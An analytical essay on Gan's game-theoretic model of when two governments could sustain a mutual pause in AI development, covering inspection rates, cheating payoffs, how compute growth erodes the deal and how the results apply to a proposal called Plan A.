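Gan built a model of when two governments would both keep a pause and pay for the inspections it needs. In the model, the follower is six months behind the leader and would take 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. At first, about 81 per cent of the follower's progress would come from learning from the leader's work, but there would be less left to learn as it got closer. At the start of a joint pause, the leader therefore has a response window of 12 months in which to discover that the follower is cheating and restart its own programme.

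Each country's payoff depends on what both of them do:

| What happens | Payoff to the country |
|---|---|
| It breaks out and its rival does not respond | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 0.6 |

Gan calculates these numbers from assumptions about the risk of catastrophe and the value of controlling advanced AI. Survival is worth 1 and full control of advanced AI is worth another 4, which the two countries share equally unless one of them breaks out. If both pause, the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent and pausing lowers each country's payoff by 0.2, so each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. If both race, the chance of catastrophe is 40 per cent and development lowers each country's payoff by 0.8, so each gets 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0.

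A country that cheats gets a payoff of 3.2 if its rival doesn't find out in time. If the rival does find out, it restarts, because racing gives it 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. Both countries then race, so the cheater gets 1.0 too. If q is the chance of escaping discovery, cheating is worth 1.0 + 2.2q on average. This is less than the 2.5 from cooperating as long as q is below 1.5/2.2, or about 68 per cent. Inspectors therefore need only about a 32 per cent chance of catching a cheater in time.

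Gan assumes that inspectors discover continuous cheating at random, at an average rate of m findings a month. The chance that they find nothing in w months is then e^(−mw), and cheating does not pay if

e^(−mw) ≤ 1.5/2.2, which means mw ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383

With a window of 12 months, m has to be at least 0.383/12, or 0.032 findings a month. At that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to discover a cheat.

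In Gan's model, monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m, where m is the monitoring rate in findings a month. Cooperating is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept a rate above 1.5/27, or 0.056 findings a month. Deterrence needs only 0.032 at the start, so both governments can gain from the deal.

### Why growing compute ends the deal

Neither country trains a stronger model during the pause, but both keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so the speed at which a cheating country could do research doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating after two years is as far behind as it was when the pause began, but its research goes four times as fast. This shortens the response window, so inspectors have to work harder to catch the cheating in time.

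| Months into the pause | Response window, in months | Findings needed per month | Payoff from cooperating, after paying for inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The two countries will pay for at most 0.056 findings a month, so they need a window of at least 0.383/0.056, or 6.9 months. The window falls below that length in month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but the inspections would cost more than the deal was worth. By month 24 each government would get 0.70 from cooperating and 1.0 from racing.

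This resembles Fearon's commitment problem, except that nobody can see the balance of power changing. The follower's best model stays just as far behind the leader's, while the follower becomes able to catch up more and more quickly.

### What moves the date

| Change to the example | Last month in which the deal is worth keeping |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
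| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worth starting |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors confirm it | 25.5 |
| The leader would get 55 per cent of control in a race | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never worth starting |
| The countries are equal, and cheating pays off only with a 12-month lead | 12.4 |

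With cheaper monitoring, the deal lasts until a cheating government would no longer have time to catch up before the pause is due to end, which is after 36 months in Gan's example. Shared safety research also helps by making cooperation safer and therefore more valuable. Each government then has less reason to cheat and is willing to pay more for inspections.

Gan's result for similar rivals is discouraging. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, even if it started six months behind. If the leader expected to win more in a race, the follower would gain less from cooperating and have more reason to cheat. Cheaper inspections could make some of these deals possible. If inspections cost half as much, for example, a window of 3.4 months would be enough, so even the follower with equal compute could agree to pause.

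A longer pause also greatly reduces the chance of catastrophe in the model. Gan starts from the worked example in Plan A, in which development at full speed has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. With two countries racing, the figure is 80 per cent. It falls to 27 per cent if both pause for 12 months, 7 per cent if they pause for 24 and 2.3 per cent if they pause for 36. But this assumes that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other. If both go on to finish, a 24-month pause still leaves a 79 per cent chance of catastrophe.

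### How far to trust the model

Gan says that no evidence supports the values given to survival and control, and the dates are sensitive to them. The payoffs also use lower chances of catastrophe than the Plan A example. With the higher chances from that example, the leader would rather wait than restart a race that would probably kill everyone, so its threat to restart would not be believable for the first six months. The deal would be worth keeping only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If development at full speed carried a 25 per cent risk, cooperation would gain so little that the deal would end almost immediately. The finding that a deadline exists is therefore much firmer than the estimate that it falls at month 18.9.

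Deterrence in the model also leaves a large risk. At the minimum level of monitoring, a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Even if both countries accepted as much monitoring as they were willing to, a breakout on the first day would succeed about half the time. Reducing that chance to 10 per cent would take 0.19 findings a month, more than three times the limit. These odds would not reassure a government that feared its rival was irrational or valued winning more than the model assumes.

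Cheating may also be less valuable than Gan assumes. In one simulation, the follower cheats from the start of a 36-month pause and overtakes the leader, which does not respond. The leader still reaches the most advanced systems first, in month 39.6, because it does research much faster once it restarts. Cheating is therefore decisive only if the follower can use its temporary lead, perhaps to attack the leader's data centres.

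Gan counts the resources that inspections use but not the information they reveal. Coe and Vaynman give that exposure as the main reason arms control is rare. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that Plan A's taps on optical cables would let governments read most of what people and companies asked their AI systems. The plan allows only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide to serve consumers without keeping any record, compared with 100 billion for uses without that protection. The scenario's author replied that the plan could work with much more private use. Even so, a government that feared exposing its secrets would value the deal less and would stop supporting it before month 18.9.

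The model shows only that cooperation is possible. If each government expects the other to race, racing remains its best choice even after both have signed and paid for the inspectors. The model also assumes that every finding is true, so governments never have to decide how to respond to a false alarm.

### Plan A's own pause

Plan A's pause would last 60 months, more than three times as long as the deal in Gan's main example, but compute would also grow more slowly. Plan A projects that compute will grow about fivefold a year until 2033, then by a factor of 1.3 to 2 a year from 2034 to 2040. In the middle of that range, compute would double about every 18 months. A rough calculation with Gan's equations, again starting from a 12-month window, suggests that at that rate the deal would be worth keeping for about four years.

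However, Plan A would make the two countries more alike. With public research and a larger Chinese share of compute, neither would have much of a lead. If cheating were worthwhile only with a 12-month lead, Gan's formula for equal rivals implies that the pause could hold for about 31 months at the slower rate of growth, roughly half its planned length. If a six-month lead were enough to make cheating worthwhile, the deal would not be worth starting.

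Plan A would also pause at a more dangerous point. The countries in Gan's example stop when AI can automate machine learning engineering, while under Plan A development would continue until AI matches top human experts. In the model, AI at that higher level does research about ten times as fast with the same chips. If a breakout could succeed in two weeks, as Davidson's figures suggest for 2033, inspectors would need about 0.8 findings a month, 14 times as many as the governments in Gan's example would pay for.

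The threat of destruction would reduce the monitoring needed if the cheat believed it. If getting caught left the cheat with nothing instead of a payoff of 1.0, inspectors would have to catch only 22 per cent of attempts in time. But if carrying out the threat also left the victim with nothing, the victim would rather race and get 1.0. The cheat would know this and have reason to doubt the threat.

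Monitoring might be much cheaper than Gan assumes. In Gan's main example it uses up more than half of what each country gains from the deal, while Plan A estimates that it would add at most 1 per cent to the cost of a data centre. If that is right, governments could afford far more inspections. But with a two-week window, they would also have to agree on what the inspectors had found, decide how to respond and carry out the response within that time.
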